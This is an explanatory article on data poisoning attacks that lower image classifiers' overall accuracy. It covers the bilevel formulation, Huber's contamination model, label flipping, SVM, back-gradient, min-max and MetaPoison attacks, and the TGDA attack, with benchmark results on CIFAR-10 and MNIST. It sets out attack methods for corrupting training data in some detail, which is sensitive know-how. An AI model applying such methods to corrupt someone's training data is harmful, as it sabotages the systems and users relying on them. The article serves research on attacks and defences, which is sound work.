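# Data poisoning of image classifiers under a fixed budget: how far optimised poisons can lower test accuracy

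## The attacker, the budget and the measure of damage

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a machine-learning model by putting altered or invented examples in its training data, rather than by breaking into the finished model. In an accuracy-degrading attack, the attacker wants the model to do badly on all the inputs it is later given. Researchers also call these "indiscriminate" attacks, or "availability" attacks because a model that errs often enough is unusable. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Spam filters were another early target.

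Image classifiers built on deep neural networks have proved harder to damage, at least for an attacker who controls only a few percent of the training images. That limit is realistic because the corrupted images arrive mixed with far more good ones. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, note that practitioners often scrape their data from the web, so an attacker can send corrupted samples to whoever is assembling a dataset or leave them online for collection.

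### CIFAR-10 and how a classifier learns from it

Much of the work on these attacks uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 in each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Training on such small images takes little compute, which matters to an attacker who may have to train the same model hundreds of times.

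A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in the 3,072 pixel values and returns ten probabilities, one per class. Training starts from random weights. The program runs a batch of images through the classifier and computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. It repeats this with more batches, usually making many full passes, called epochs, through the training set.

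After training, the model labels 10,000 test images that it was not trained on, and its test accuracy is the share it labels correctly. Random guessing would score 10%. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) reports 94.95% for ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, after clean training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.4% for a short 12-epoch procedure.

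Both groups set aside some of the 50,000 training images as a validation set, which is used to check a model without touching the test set. Lu and colleagues trained on 35,000 images and kept 15,000 for validation; Engstrom and colleagues trained on 40,000 and kept 10,000. Each group's budget has to be read relative to the number of images it trained on.

### What sets this attack apart from other poisoning

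Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one or a few particular test images without changing its other predictions. A backdoor attack trains the model to misclassify any image that carries a chosen trigger. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a traffic-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed limits when they had a yellow sticker on them. To make unlearnable examples, someone, often the data's owner, perturbs most or all of the images in a training set so that nobody else can train a useful model on them.

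An attacker trying to lower overall accuracy with a small budget has a harder job than any of these. Large networks have room to memorise unusual examples, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that such networks can absorb poisoned samples without doing much worse on ordinary ones. This helps an attacker planting a backdoor, because the planted behaviour can stay inactive while the model appears to work normally. But it is the main obstacle to making the model fail across the board, since the network may memorise the poisoned images and classify ordinary ones as before.

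### The bilevel problem

Let $D_{tr}$ be the clean training set, $D_p$ the set of poisons, $D_v$ a validation set, and $L(D, w)$ the average loss of a model with weights $w$ on the data $D$. Lu and colleagues wrote the attacker's task in 2022 as

$$\max_{D_p} \; L(D_v, w_*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w} \, L(D_{tr} \cup D_p, \, w).$$

It is easiest to read from the right. The victim trains on clean images and poisons together and arrives at weights $w_*$ that make the training loss small. The attacker chooses the poisons so that these same weights give a large loss on the validation images. This is called a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside the other. Game theorists call it a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) still uses this formulation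 to test a new general-purpose method for bilevel problems.

The attacker and the victim have different losses. It would be simpler for the attacker to maximise the training loss that the victim minimises, but Lu and colleagues object that this loss need not reflect how the poisons affect accuracy on test data. An image that the model cannot fit raises the training loss whether or not it harms the model's predictions on other images.

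Why is the problem hard? The validation loss depends on the validation images and the weights, and no pixel of any poison appears in it. An attacker who differentiates it directly with respect to the poisons gets zero. The poisons act only through the weights that training produces, so the chain rule has to go through them:

$$\frac{\partial L(D_v, w_*)}{\partial D_p} = \frac{\partial L(D_v, w_*)}{\partial w_*} \cdot \frac{\partial w_*}{\partial D_p}.$$

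The first factor is routine to compute. The second describes how much each trained weight would change if any one pixel of a poison changed slightly. A thousand CIFAR-10 images have about three million pixel values, so for a network of ten million weights, the full table of derivatives would have some thirty trillion entries. The attacker only needs the product of this table with the first factor and doesn't have to write the table out, but the product still depends on every step that the victim's optimiser took. It also goes out of date whenever the poisons change, since new poisons lead to new weights.

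The training loss of a deep network has many minima, so treating $w_*$ as the only minimiser is a simplification. The final weights depend on the starting weights, the order of the images and when the victim stops training. Engstrom and colleagues instead write $\theta(X')$ for the weights the victim's procedure returns when it runs on the modified training set $X'$. The attacker then maximises the expected loss of $\theta(X')$ on a new image from the same source as the training data.

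### What the attacker knows

Lu and colleagues sort accuracy-degrading attacks into three grades by how much the attacker knows. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, the test data, the model's architecture and the training procedure. A "training-only" attacker has all of these except the test data. A "training-data-only" attacker has just the training images and labels. Lu and colleagues study the training-only attacker, as do Engstrom and colleagues. In both cases the attacker also has a validation set, drawn from the same source as the training images, to use in place of the unseen test images.

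Keeping the test set from the attacker prevents overfitting to it, just as it does with an honest trainer. An attacker who could tune poisons against the 10,000 test images might find ones that hurt the model on those images but on few others. The measured damage would then be a poor guide to the model's performance on new images.

It is generous to assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure. NIST classes this knowledge as white-box access and notes that attackers who lack it usually craft their poisons against a substitute model and hope that the damage carries over to the real one. White-box attacks are still useful to study because they come closer to the worst case, which defenders need to know about. But the accuracy drop an attack achieves is only a lower bound on what the best possible poisons could do, and a small drop may only mean that the attacker's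 optimiser was weak.

### Huber's contamination model

Statisticians had a version of this problem long before there were neural networks to poison. In 1964 Peter Huber asked how to estimate a quantity when most of the data come from a well-behaved distribution and a small fraction come from somewhere else. In the notation of Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the data follow a mixture

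$$P = (1-\epsilon)X + \epsilon N,$$

where $X$ is the distribution of interest and $N$ is noise of the adversary's choosing.

The textbook case is estimating the centre of a bell curve. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, compares the mean and the median. An adversary can shift the mean by any amount by moving a single data point far enough. The median has an error of order $1/\sqrt{n} + \epsilon$ on $n$ points, and more data shrinks only the first term. No estimator can remove the second term. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why. For two bell curves whose centres lie about $\epsilon$ apart, an adversary can choose the noise so that both produce exactly the same mixture, and then it is impossible to tell which one was the true source, however much data there is.

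Attacks published up to 2023 suggested that deep networks were robust to poisoning. Engstrom and colleagues judged that standard training seemed "quite robust to maliciously-inserted data". One might expect networks to be fragile, because training a classifier means minimising an average loss, which is much more like taking a mean than a median. It remained unclear whether the networks themselves were robust or only appeared so because the bilevel problem is hard to solve.

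Huber's adversary can only add points, and does so without seeing the clean sample. Kamath also describes a stronger adversary, who inspects the sample first and then replaces any fraction $\epsilon$ of it. (Learning theorists make a similar distinction between "malicious" noise, where the adversary adds points, and "nasty" noise, where the adversary may also remove them.) Engstrom and colleagues link their attack to Huber's model, but it falls between that model and the stronger one. Their attacker sees the clean data and replaces images, as the stronger adversary does. But the replaced images are the first ones in a randomly shuffled training set, so the attacker can't choose which clean images are removed, and those that remain are still a fair sample.

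### Replacing images and adding them

Papers on poisoning state budgets in two ways, and the same percentage means slightly different things in each.

If the attacker replaces images, the training set stays at $n$ images and the budget $\epsilon$ is the fraction that is poisoned. The victim trains on $(1-\epsilon)n$ clean images and $\epsilon n$ poisons. Engstrom and colleagues replaced 1,000 of 40,000 images, or 2.5%.

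If the attacker adds images, the budget $\epsilon_d$ is again a fraction of the clean set, but all the clean images stay and the total grows to $(1+\epsilon_d)n$. The poisoned share of what the victim trains on is therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{\epsilon_d}{1+\epsilon_d}.$$

Lu and colleagues used this convention in 2023. For their smallest CIFAR-10 budget, 3%, they added 1,050 poisons to 35,000 images, so poisons made up 2.9% of the resulting 36,050 images.

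| Budget | Clean images kept | Poisons | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 40,000 replaced (2.5%) | 39,000 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 3% added to 35,000 | 35,000 | 1,050 | 2.9% |
| 10% added to 35,000 | 35,000 | 3,500 | 9.1% |
| 100% added to 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 50% |

Conversely, replacing a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data gives the same mixture as an added budget of $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$. Replacing 1,000 of 40,000 images, or 2.5%, is equivalent to adding 1,000 to 39,000 clean images, a budget of 2.56%. At a few percent, the choice of convention hardly matters and cannot explain a large disagreement between two published results. It matters a lot at large budgets, where adding 100% means that only half the resulting data is poisoned.

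The conventions also give the attacker different powers. Adding images requires no access to the victim's files, whereas Lu and colleagues consider direct changes to existing training data less realistic because the attacker must first have compromised the victim's database. The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because someone who scrapes a fixed number of pictures from the web can collect some of the attacker's in place of clean ones, without any break-in.

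A budget limits how many images the attacker may poison but not how each one may be changed, so attacks with equal budgets can differ considerably. Some change only the pixels, while others also change the labels. Some must keep every pixel within the normal range from 0 to 1 (the valid-image constraint).

### Measuring the damage

The standard measure of damage is the accuracy drop, which is test accuracy after clean training minus test accuracy after retraining on the poisoned set, in percentage points. Retraining is essential because the poisons have to work on a newly trained model. Lu and colleagues retrain from scratch until the model converges, and use the same random seed for every attack they compare. The attacker optimises loss because accuracy changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. But reporting the result as loss would be misleading, because a few confidently wrong predictions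 can raise the average loss a lot while barely lowering accuracy.

The budget is the natural yardstick for how large a drop in accuracy should count as a success, as a crude attack shows. Suppose the attacker may pick 1,000 of 40,000 training images, about a quarter of one class. If a quarter of the automobiles were of some recognisable type, the attacker could relabel all of them as trucks. A model that learned these labels faithfully would also call such cars trucks at test time, and would misclassify up to 2.5% of the test images. The attacker would have corrupted 2.5% of the training data and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. No learner can be sure of avoiding this loss, because the corrupted data look just like clean data from a world in which those vehicles are trucks. Diakonikolas and Kane give the same reason for the bell curve.

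For accuracy to fall by more than the budget, each poison has to spoil the model's answers on images that it does not resemble, and the poisons have to outweigh clean images that outnumber them by nearly forty to one. Earlier attacks had mixed results, and Engstrom and colleagues wrote in 2025 that achieving even a drop larger than the budget had "proven challenging". Lu and colleagues report that their 2022 attack, with 3% added, lowered a small network's accuracy by 1.11 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is well under the budget. The same attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 points, which is above it. The attack by Engstrom and colleagues replaced 2.5% of a CIFAR-10 classifier's training images and lowered its accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, a drop of 14.4 points, or nearly six points for each percent of the training set replaced.

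## Label flipping and the first gradient-based attacks

Label flipping is the simplest accuracy-degrading attack. The attacker copies some training images and gives the copies wrong labels without changing the pixels. This requires no optimisation or knowledge of the victim's model. Lu and colleagues included label flipping in their 2022 benchmark, with a budget of 3% added images. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 1.52 points for logistic regression, a linear model that scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values. It fell by 0.01 points, or one test image in 10,000, for a small convolutional network, which passes filters over the image before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 0.16 points.

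Scattered wrong labels do little harm to a network because they contradict one another. If the attacker mislabels some sevens as ones, others as fours and others as nines, the correctly labelled sevens outnumber each of these groups, even when mislabelled images are as common as clean ones. When Lu and colleagues added that many poisoned images, a budget of 100%, the convolutional network lost only 0.07 points. This loss is surprisingly small, given that their main MNIST experiments used a fixed rule that turns label *y* into 10 − *y*. Under such a rule, half of all sevens would be labelled 3, and the training data would not favour the correct label. The result therefore does not show that every choice of wrong labels is harmless to a network at that budget.

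Simpler models than neural networks can also resist random label flips. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, replaced the labels of 5%, 10% and 20% of 8,000 MNIST images with random wrong ones. Logistic regression lost 2.4, 4.2 and 7.1 points of accuracy, each time less than the budget. A random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points, which could be chance with only 2,000 test images. A forest, like a large network, can memorise mislabelled images, whereas a linear model has to compromise between them and the clean ones.

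### Poisoning a support vector machine

An attacker who only changes labels doesn't use the pixels. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out how to use them against a support vector machine, which in its basic form separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its hinge loss is zero for a training image that lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and otherwise grows in proportion to how far the image falls short. The training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and training ends at the bottom, where the gradient is zero.

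That condition gives the attacker the derivative that the bilevel problem calls for. Write $x_p$ for the pixels of one poison. At the end of training,

$$\nabla_w L(D_{tr} \cup \{x_p\}, \, w_*) = 0.$$

If the attacker changes $x_p$ slightly, the bowl shifts, and $w_*$ has to move to the new bottom for the gradient to be zero again. Differentiating the equation with respect to $x_p$ gives the size of that move:

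$$\frac{\partial w_*}{\partial x_p} = -H^{-1} \, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w \, \partial x_p}.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. The right-hand factor measures how much a change in the poison changes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights. $H^{-1}$ converts that into a change in the weights, which is smaller where the loss curves more sharply. The simplest case is estimating a mean. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$ averaged over $n$ points, the Hessian is 1 and the other factor is $-1/n$, so the formula correctly predicts that moving one point shifts the mean by $1/n$ of the distance moved.

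Multiplying this derivative by the gradient of the validation loss tells the attacker how to alter each pixel. The hinge loss has a kink where ordinary second derivatives don't exist, so Biggio and colleagues applied the same idea to equations that hold at the optimum for the images exactly on the edge of the margin. These equations stay valid only while the same images lie on that edge, so the attack had to take many tiny steps.

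The attacker copies an image from one class, flips its label to the other class, and then alternates between retraining the classifier and adjusting the image's pixels slightly in the direction that raises the validation loss. Biggio and colleagues tested this attack on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they present, adding one poison raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than flipping the label alone did. The lower stroke of a 7 labelled as a 1 gradually straightened, making the digit look more like a 1.

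A budget of 1% lowered test accuracy by ten percentage points or more. A linear classifier has a single boundary and can't bend it to fit exceptions, so a poison that shifts the boundary changes the model's predictions for many images that look nothing like the poison.

### Unrolling part of the training run

The formula works poorly for neural networks. For a network with 450,000 weights, $H$ would have about 200 billion entries. An attacker can avoid writing $H$ out by computing only its products with vectors, but the formula still assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that deep-network training often stops before it gets close enough to such a point.

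Their back-gradient attack differentiates through the training steps instead. The attacker trains the model for $T$ steps of gradient descent,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla_w L(D_{tr} \cup \{x_p\}, \, w_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each step is a differentiable function of the poison and the previous weights, so the chain rule can work back from the last step to the first. At every step the attacker computes how the poison affected that update, multiplies this by the effect of the updated weights on the final validation loss, and adds the result to a running total. By the time the calculation reaches the first step, the total is the gradient for the poison's pixels.

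The usual way of doing this stores all $T$ sets of weights, which takes too much memory for a large model. Muñoz-González and colleagues recovered the earlier weights by running gradient descent in reverse, adding back each update that training had subtracted. They also cut the training short, at between 60 and 200 steps in the experiments for which they give a number, because an incomplete run can already give a usable gradient. (Differentiating through a full training run of a deep network for this purpose had to wait for the metagradient attack of 2025.)

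Adding 60 poisons to 1,000 MNIST digits nearly doubled the test error of logistic regression. In the one test on a convolutional network, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained it on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 and added ten poisons. The network's error rose slightly but not significantly, while the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3% under the same conditions. They took this as a hint that deep networks are more resilient. But the poisons they made for the network were almost indistinguishable from the original digits, so perhaps the optimiser had failed to find better ones.

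Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, optimised each poison for its effect after a single training step. They estimated the gradient by slightly altering each pixel of a poison separately and measuring the change in loss, which takes 784 trials for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. They then trained a second network to produce poisons up to 239 times as fast, though these did slightly less damage. They tested the poisons by updating an already trained network on them, so the results don't show how much the same poisons would harm a network trained from scratch.

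### Giving the attacker the victim's loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, avoided the awkward derivative by changing the attacker's goal. In their min-max attack, the attacker maximises the very loss that the victim minimises, summed over clean images and poisons:

$$\max_{D_p} \min_w \; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p, \, w).$$

They justify the substitution by noting that the total loss is never smaller than the part from the clean images, which is a fair guide to the test loss as long as the model does not overfit.

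When the loss is convex and the dataset is large, swapping the order of the maximum and the minimum weakens the attack only slightly and makes it very simple. The attacker repeatedly finds the permitted image and label that the current model fits worst, adds them to the poisons, and moves the model one step towards fitting both this poison and the clean data, until the budget runs out. Steinhardt and colleagues used the same calculation to put an approximate upper bound on the damage any attack could do. With 3% added, their attack raised the error of a linear classifier of film reviews from 12% to 23%.

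A shared loss also rewards poisons that are merely hard to fit. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, addressed this with target parameters, the weights of a deliberately bad model that the attacker wants retraining to produce. They allowed only poisons that the bad model fits well, so that the victim can reduce its loss on them by moving towards the bad model. The attacker usually gets the bad model by training on a large number of flipped labels. This works for linear classifiers but gives the attacker almost no usable target for neural networks, since in tests by Lu and colleagues even a 100% budget of flipped labels left the model nearly as accurate as before.

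### The benchmark at 3%

Lu and colleagues ran these attacks on MNIST with 42,000 training images and 1,260 added poisons. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points, and a negative number means the poisoned model was more accurate than the clean one.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network | Hours to attack the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
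| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 | 63 |
| Min-max with target parameters | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 246 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 |

The back-gradient attack on the convolutional network took ninety days of computing, about 1.7 hours per poison, and caused nine extra mistakes on 10,000 test images. A different random seed might change the test accuracy by as much. Lu and colleagues did not try this attack on CIFAR-10 because it takes so much computing time.

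The min-max attack raised the convolutional network's test accuracy. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the attacker and victim sharing the same loss, and TGDA, an attack they introduced in the same paper, provides good evidence for this explanation. Against logistic regression, TGDA lowered test accuracy by 2.79 points when it maximised the validation loss, but by only 0.02 points when it maximised the victim's training loss.

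More surprisingly, none of the attacks lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by even three points with a 3% budget, whereas a single poison in a hundred had lowered the support vector machine's accuracy by ten points or more. The models and tasks differ, but Lu and colleagues found that the size of the training set matters too. When they trained classifiers to tell 1s from 7s and kept the poisons at 3%, both the 2012 attack and the back-gradient attack did less damage as the training set grew. Similarly, Koh and colleagues found that one of their own gradient attacks had no appreciable effect at 3% on the full set of some 13,000 1s and 7s, although their victim also filtered out suspicious points before training.

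Poisons that keep the same share of the total loss do less damage in a larger training set, probably because a hundred images leave most of a linear model's 784 pixel weights only loosely determined. A poison can then move the weights a long way in directions that the clean images hardly constrain, and thousands of images leave fewer such directions. If so, part of the damage in the early experiments came from the shortage of clean data, and a percentage budget alone is not enough to compare attacks fairly across training sets of different sizes.

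Small training sets also made it hard to see the drawbacks of making poisons one at a time. A three percent budget allows three poisons in a training set of 100 images, but 1,260 in a set of 42,000. For a linear classifier with two classes, the attacker can avoid making so many different poisons, because Koh and colleagues proved that many copies of two poisons, one per class, can be as effective as any more varied set. Their proof does not cover deep networks, where the attacker may need many different poisons that work together. Such combinations are hard to find by adjusting one poison while holding the other 1,259 fixed.

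### MetaPoison

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) later avoided most of these handicaps in *MetaPoison*. They optimised all their poisons together, against deep networks, and gave the attacker a separate loss. Their method targeted one chosen test image at a time. They had noticed that poisons tuned on a single network overfit to it, working on that network at that stage of its training but failing on a new one with different random initial weights.

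To remedy this, they worked with 24 networks at once, each at a different epoch of its training. In each of 60 rounds, the attacker copies every network, trains the copies for two steps on data that include the poisons, and computes the attacker's loss on the chosen image. The attacker averages this loss over the 24 copies, differentiates it through the two steps, and adjusts the poisons' pixels. The original networks then train for one more epoch, and any that has reached the end of its schedule starts again from new random weights.

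Huang and colleagues use only two steps, whereas the back-gradient attack uses 60 or more. They argue that the first few steps capture most of the gradient, while later ones accumulate numerical error and tie the poisons to one particular training run. The approach worked well for targeted attacks. When they replaced 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images with poisoned versions, 40% to 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the classes involved. Overall accuracy hardly changed except at a budget of 10%, and stable accuracy is an advantage for a targeted attacker.

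Lu and colleagues adapted MetaPoison to lower overall accuracy, keeping its two-step lookahead and 24 networks. With 3% poisoned data added to CIFAR-10, the adapted attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 2.05 points after 108 hours of computing, and that of a smaller convolutional network by 1.13 points. The drop on ResNet-18 was almost thirteen times that from label flipping, but still smaller than the 3% budget. Lu and colleagues attribute the modest result to the method's origin as a targeted attack, but the short lookahead probably also contributed. Poisons that lower overall accuracy have to keep their effect through thousands of training steps in which the clean images pull the weights back, and a two-step lookahead covers almost none of that process.

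## The TGDA attack of 2022: estimating how the model will respond

MetaPoison looks two training steps ahead. In 2022, Lu and colleagues introduced total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), an attack that looks ahead to the end of training without following every step. It uses a formula for how the final weights shift when the poisons change. Engstrom and colleagues credit the TGDA paper with pioneering accuracy-degrading attacks on deep neural networks.

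### A game in which the attacker moves first

In the Stackelberg game, the attacker is the leader and the trainer is the follower. The trainer minimises the loss $f(D_p, w) = L(D_{tr} \cup D_p, w)$, and the attacker maximises the loss $\ell(w) = L(D_v, w)$.

If the attacker and the trainer moved at the same time, the attacker would have to treat the weights as fixed, and no change to any pixel would affect $\ell$. The attacker can therefore work out which way to change a pixel only by anticipating how the trainer will respond.

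Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, studied how two players can solve such a game by taking small gradient steps. The follower steps down the gradient of its own loss. The leader uses the total derivative of its loss, which includes the effect of its move on the follower's reply. The leader must also learn more slowly than the follower, so that the follower stays close to its best reply. They proved that in zero-sum games, where one player's loss is the other's gain, the process can settle only at equilibria. Poisoning with a separate validation loss is not zero-sum, so the guarantee is weaker, and the process may settle at a stable point that is not an equilibrium.

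### The total derivative

The formula that Biggio and colleagues derived for the response of the weights to a single poison works equally well for all the poisons together. Let $H$ again be the Hessian of the training loss, and let $C = \partial^2 f / \partial w \, \partial D_p$ be the cross-derivative, now with an entry for every weight and every pixel of every poison. A small change $dD_p$ in the poisons moves the trained weights by

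$$dw_* = -H^{-1} C \, dD_p.$$

The attacker's loss changes by the product of this movement and the gradient $\nabla_w \ell$. The total derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to the poisons is therefore

$$\frac{d\ell}{dD_p} = -\,C^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_w \ell.$$

(The general formula has one more term, for the leader's direct influence on its own loss. In poisoning that term is zero.)

The order of multiplication matters because going from left to right would require a table with one entry for every pair of pixel and weight. The attacker avoids this by going from right to left, first computing $v = H^{-1} \nabla_w \ell$, which has just one number per weight. If the weights are at a proper minimum of the training loss, $v$ is the direction in which a small move of the weights raises the attacker's loss the most for a given rise in the training loss. The attacker then multiplies this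 same $v$ by $-C^{\top}$ for every poison to find how to change its pixels so that training pushes the weights further along $v$.

The Hessian $H$ of ResNet-18 is far too large to store or invert, but the attacker only needs the solution of the linear system $Hv = \nabla_w \ell$. The method of conjugate gradients starts from a guess for $v$ and improves it in rounds. Each round measures how far $Hv$ is from the right-hand side and corrects $v$ along a direction chosen so that the new correction does not undo the earlier ones. This requires only the product of $H$ with one vector $u$. The program computes it by taking the inner product of the training loss gradient with $u$, which is a single number, and differentiating that number with respect to the weights. This takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. An exact answer could take as many rounds as there are weights, so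 in practice the attacker stops much earlier and accepts an approximation.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the model is a single number $w$, and training fits it to points on a line by minimising the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-z)^2$ over the points $z$. All the clean points lie at 0. The poisons make up a share $\lambda$ of the data and all lie at $x$. The training loss is

$$f(x, w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda)\,w^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\,(w-x)^2.$$

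Its derivative with respect to $w$ is $w - \lambda x$, so training ends at $w_* = \lambda x$, the weighted mean. The second derivative is 1 and the cross-derivative is $-\lambda$. Putting these into the formula gives

$$\frac{d\ell}{dx} = -(-\lambda) \cdot 1^{-1} \cdot \ell'(w_*) = \lambda\, \ell'(w_*).$$

Differentiating $\ell(\lambda x)$ directly gives the same result. With 3% poisons added, $\lambda$ is 0.029, so moving all the poisons by one unit shifts the model by 0.029.

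If the validation points also lie at 0 and $\ell(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, the total derivative is $\lambda^2 x$. This is zero at $x = 0$, so it gives an attacker who starts with exact copies of the clean data no direction in which to move the poisons. For a real network, the total derivative at this starting point is usually nonzero, because the network fits its training images better than new ones and the validation gradient is not zero when training ends.

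The same model also relates TGDA to attacks that unroll part of the training run. If the trainer takes $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ from a fixed start, moving the poisons by one unit shifts the final $w$ by $(1-(1-\eta)^T)\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.1$, an attacker who unrolls two steps accounts for 19% of the full response, and one who unrolls twenty accounts for 88%. Lu and colleagues point out that TGDA corresponds to letting the number of steps go to infinity.

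### Generating all the poisons at once

Earlier attacks mostly adjusted the pixels of one poison at a time. Lu and colleagues instead produced the poisons with a trained autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce the image it is given. Their CIFAR-10 autoencoder has three convolutional layers followed by three layers that perform the reverse operation.

Before the attack, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the training images, and the classifier trains for 100 epochs on clean data. The attacker then takes the first 3% of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 1,050 images, and feeds each image and its label into the autoencoder. The outputs are the poisons, and at first they look almost the same as the originals. The originals also stay in the training set.

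The attacker and the trainer now take turns for 200 epochs. The attacker computes the total derivative, uses the chain rule to extend it from the pixels to the autoencoder's weights, and takes one step that raises the validation loss. The trainer then takes 20 ordinary gradient steps on the clean images and poisons together. After the last epoch, the autoencoder produces the final poisons, and a new classifier is trained from scratch on the enlarged training set with the same settings as the clean classifier.

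The attack changes images but not their labels, which researchers call a "clean-label" attack. A picture of a truck stays labelled as a truck, so someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong. The attack sets no explicit limit on how far a poison may depart from its original. Lu and colleagues found that their poisons for neural networks still looked much like ordinary training images, but those for logistic regression were visibly altered.

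The attacker adjusts the autoencoder rather than individual pixels, so the running time does not depend on the number of poisons, although the damage grows only slowly at larger budgets. But the attacker can only use poisons that this small network can generate, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it may not be expressive enough to produce very strong poisons against neural networks.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

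With 3% poisoned data added, the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell 5.54 points, from 94.95% to 89.41%. A small convolutional network fell 4.29 points, from 69.44% to 65.15%. Both figures are averages of three runs that differed by about a tenth of a point or less. The drop on ResNet-18 is well over twice that of the adapted MetaPoison. Lu and colleagues also tried error-minimising noise, a method for making unlearnable examples. At the same budget, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.19 points.

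For both networks, the drop in accuracy exceeded the attacker's budget. In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, Lu (2025) nevertheless describes the loss of accuracy in neural networks as consistently lower than the budget. That is true of the MNIST networks but not of the CIFAR-10 results in the same thesis.

On MNIST, TGDA only equalled the best earlier attack against logistic regression, but it did much better against neural networks. It lowered test accuracy by 1.50 points on the three-layer network and 1.11 points on the convolutional network, about four and twelve times the drops from the best earlier attacks. The attack on the convolutional network took 75 hours, far less time than the back-gradient attack.

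Lu and colleagues found that the algorithm as written needed too much computation for ResNet-18, so they split the data into eight parts and ran a separate attack on each. This took 162 hours on eight GPUs, or about 1,300 GPU-hours for 1,050 poisons if that is elapsed time with all eight running throughout. The split meant that poisons from different parts could not adapt to one another. Each part would also have held only some 4,400 clean images, and smaller training sets are easier to poison, so the attacks may have been optimised against a more easily poisoned model than the final one. The poisons still lowered accuracy when the model was retrained on the full set. Repeating the experiment may require rebuilding this arrangement, because the official code release, *TGDA Attack*, lists only the small convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

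### Varying the attack

Lu and colleagues changed parts of the method one at a time on MNIST to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points with 3% poisoned data added. They did not test the changes in step counts on the convolutional network.

| Version of the attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: 1 attacker step, 20 trainer steps | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
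| Trainer moves first | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder not trained beforehand | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Trainer restarts from clean weights each time | 2.41 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| 1 attacker step, no trainer steps | 0.05 | 0.02 | – |
| 1 attacker step, 1 trainer step | 2.38 | 1.01 | – |
| 20 attacker steps, 1 trainer step | 3.06 | 1.71 | – |
| 20 attacker steps, 20 trainer steps | 2.57 | 1.19 | – |

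The attack has almost no effect when the trainer never updates the model's weights. The total derivative only describes small changes around the current weights, so an attacker who keeps using the clean model's weights soon relies on outdated information.

The autoencoder's initial training also makes a large difference. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that poisons need to resemble clean images to work. But a trained autoencoder is also a better starting point for optimisation than one with random weights, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

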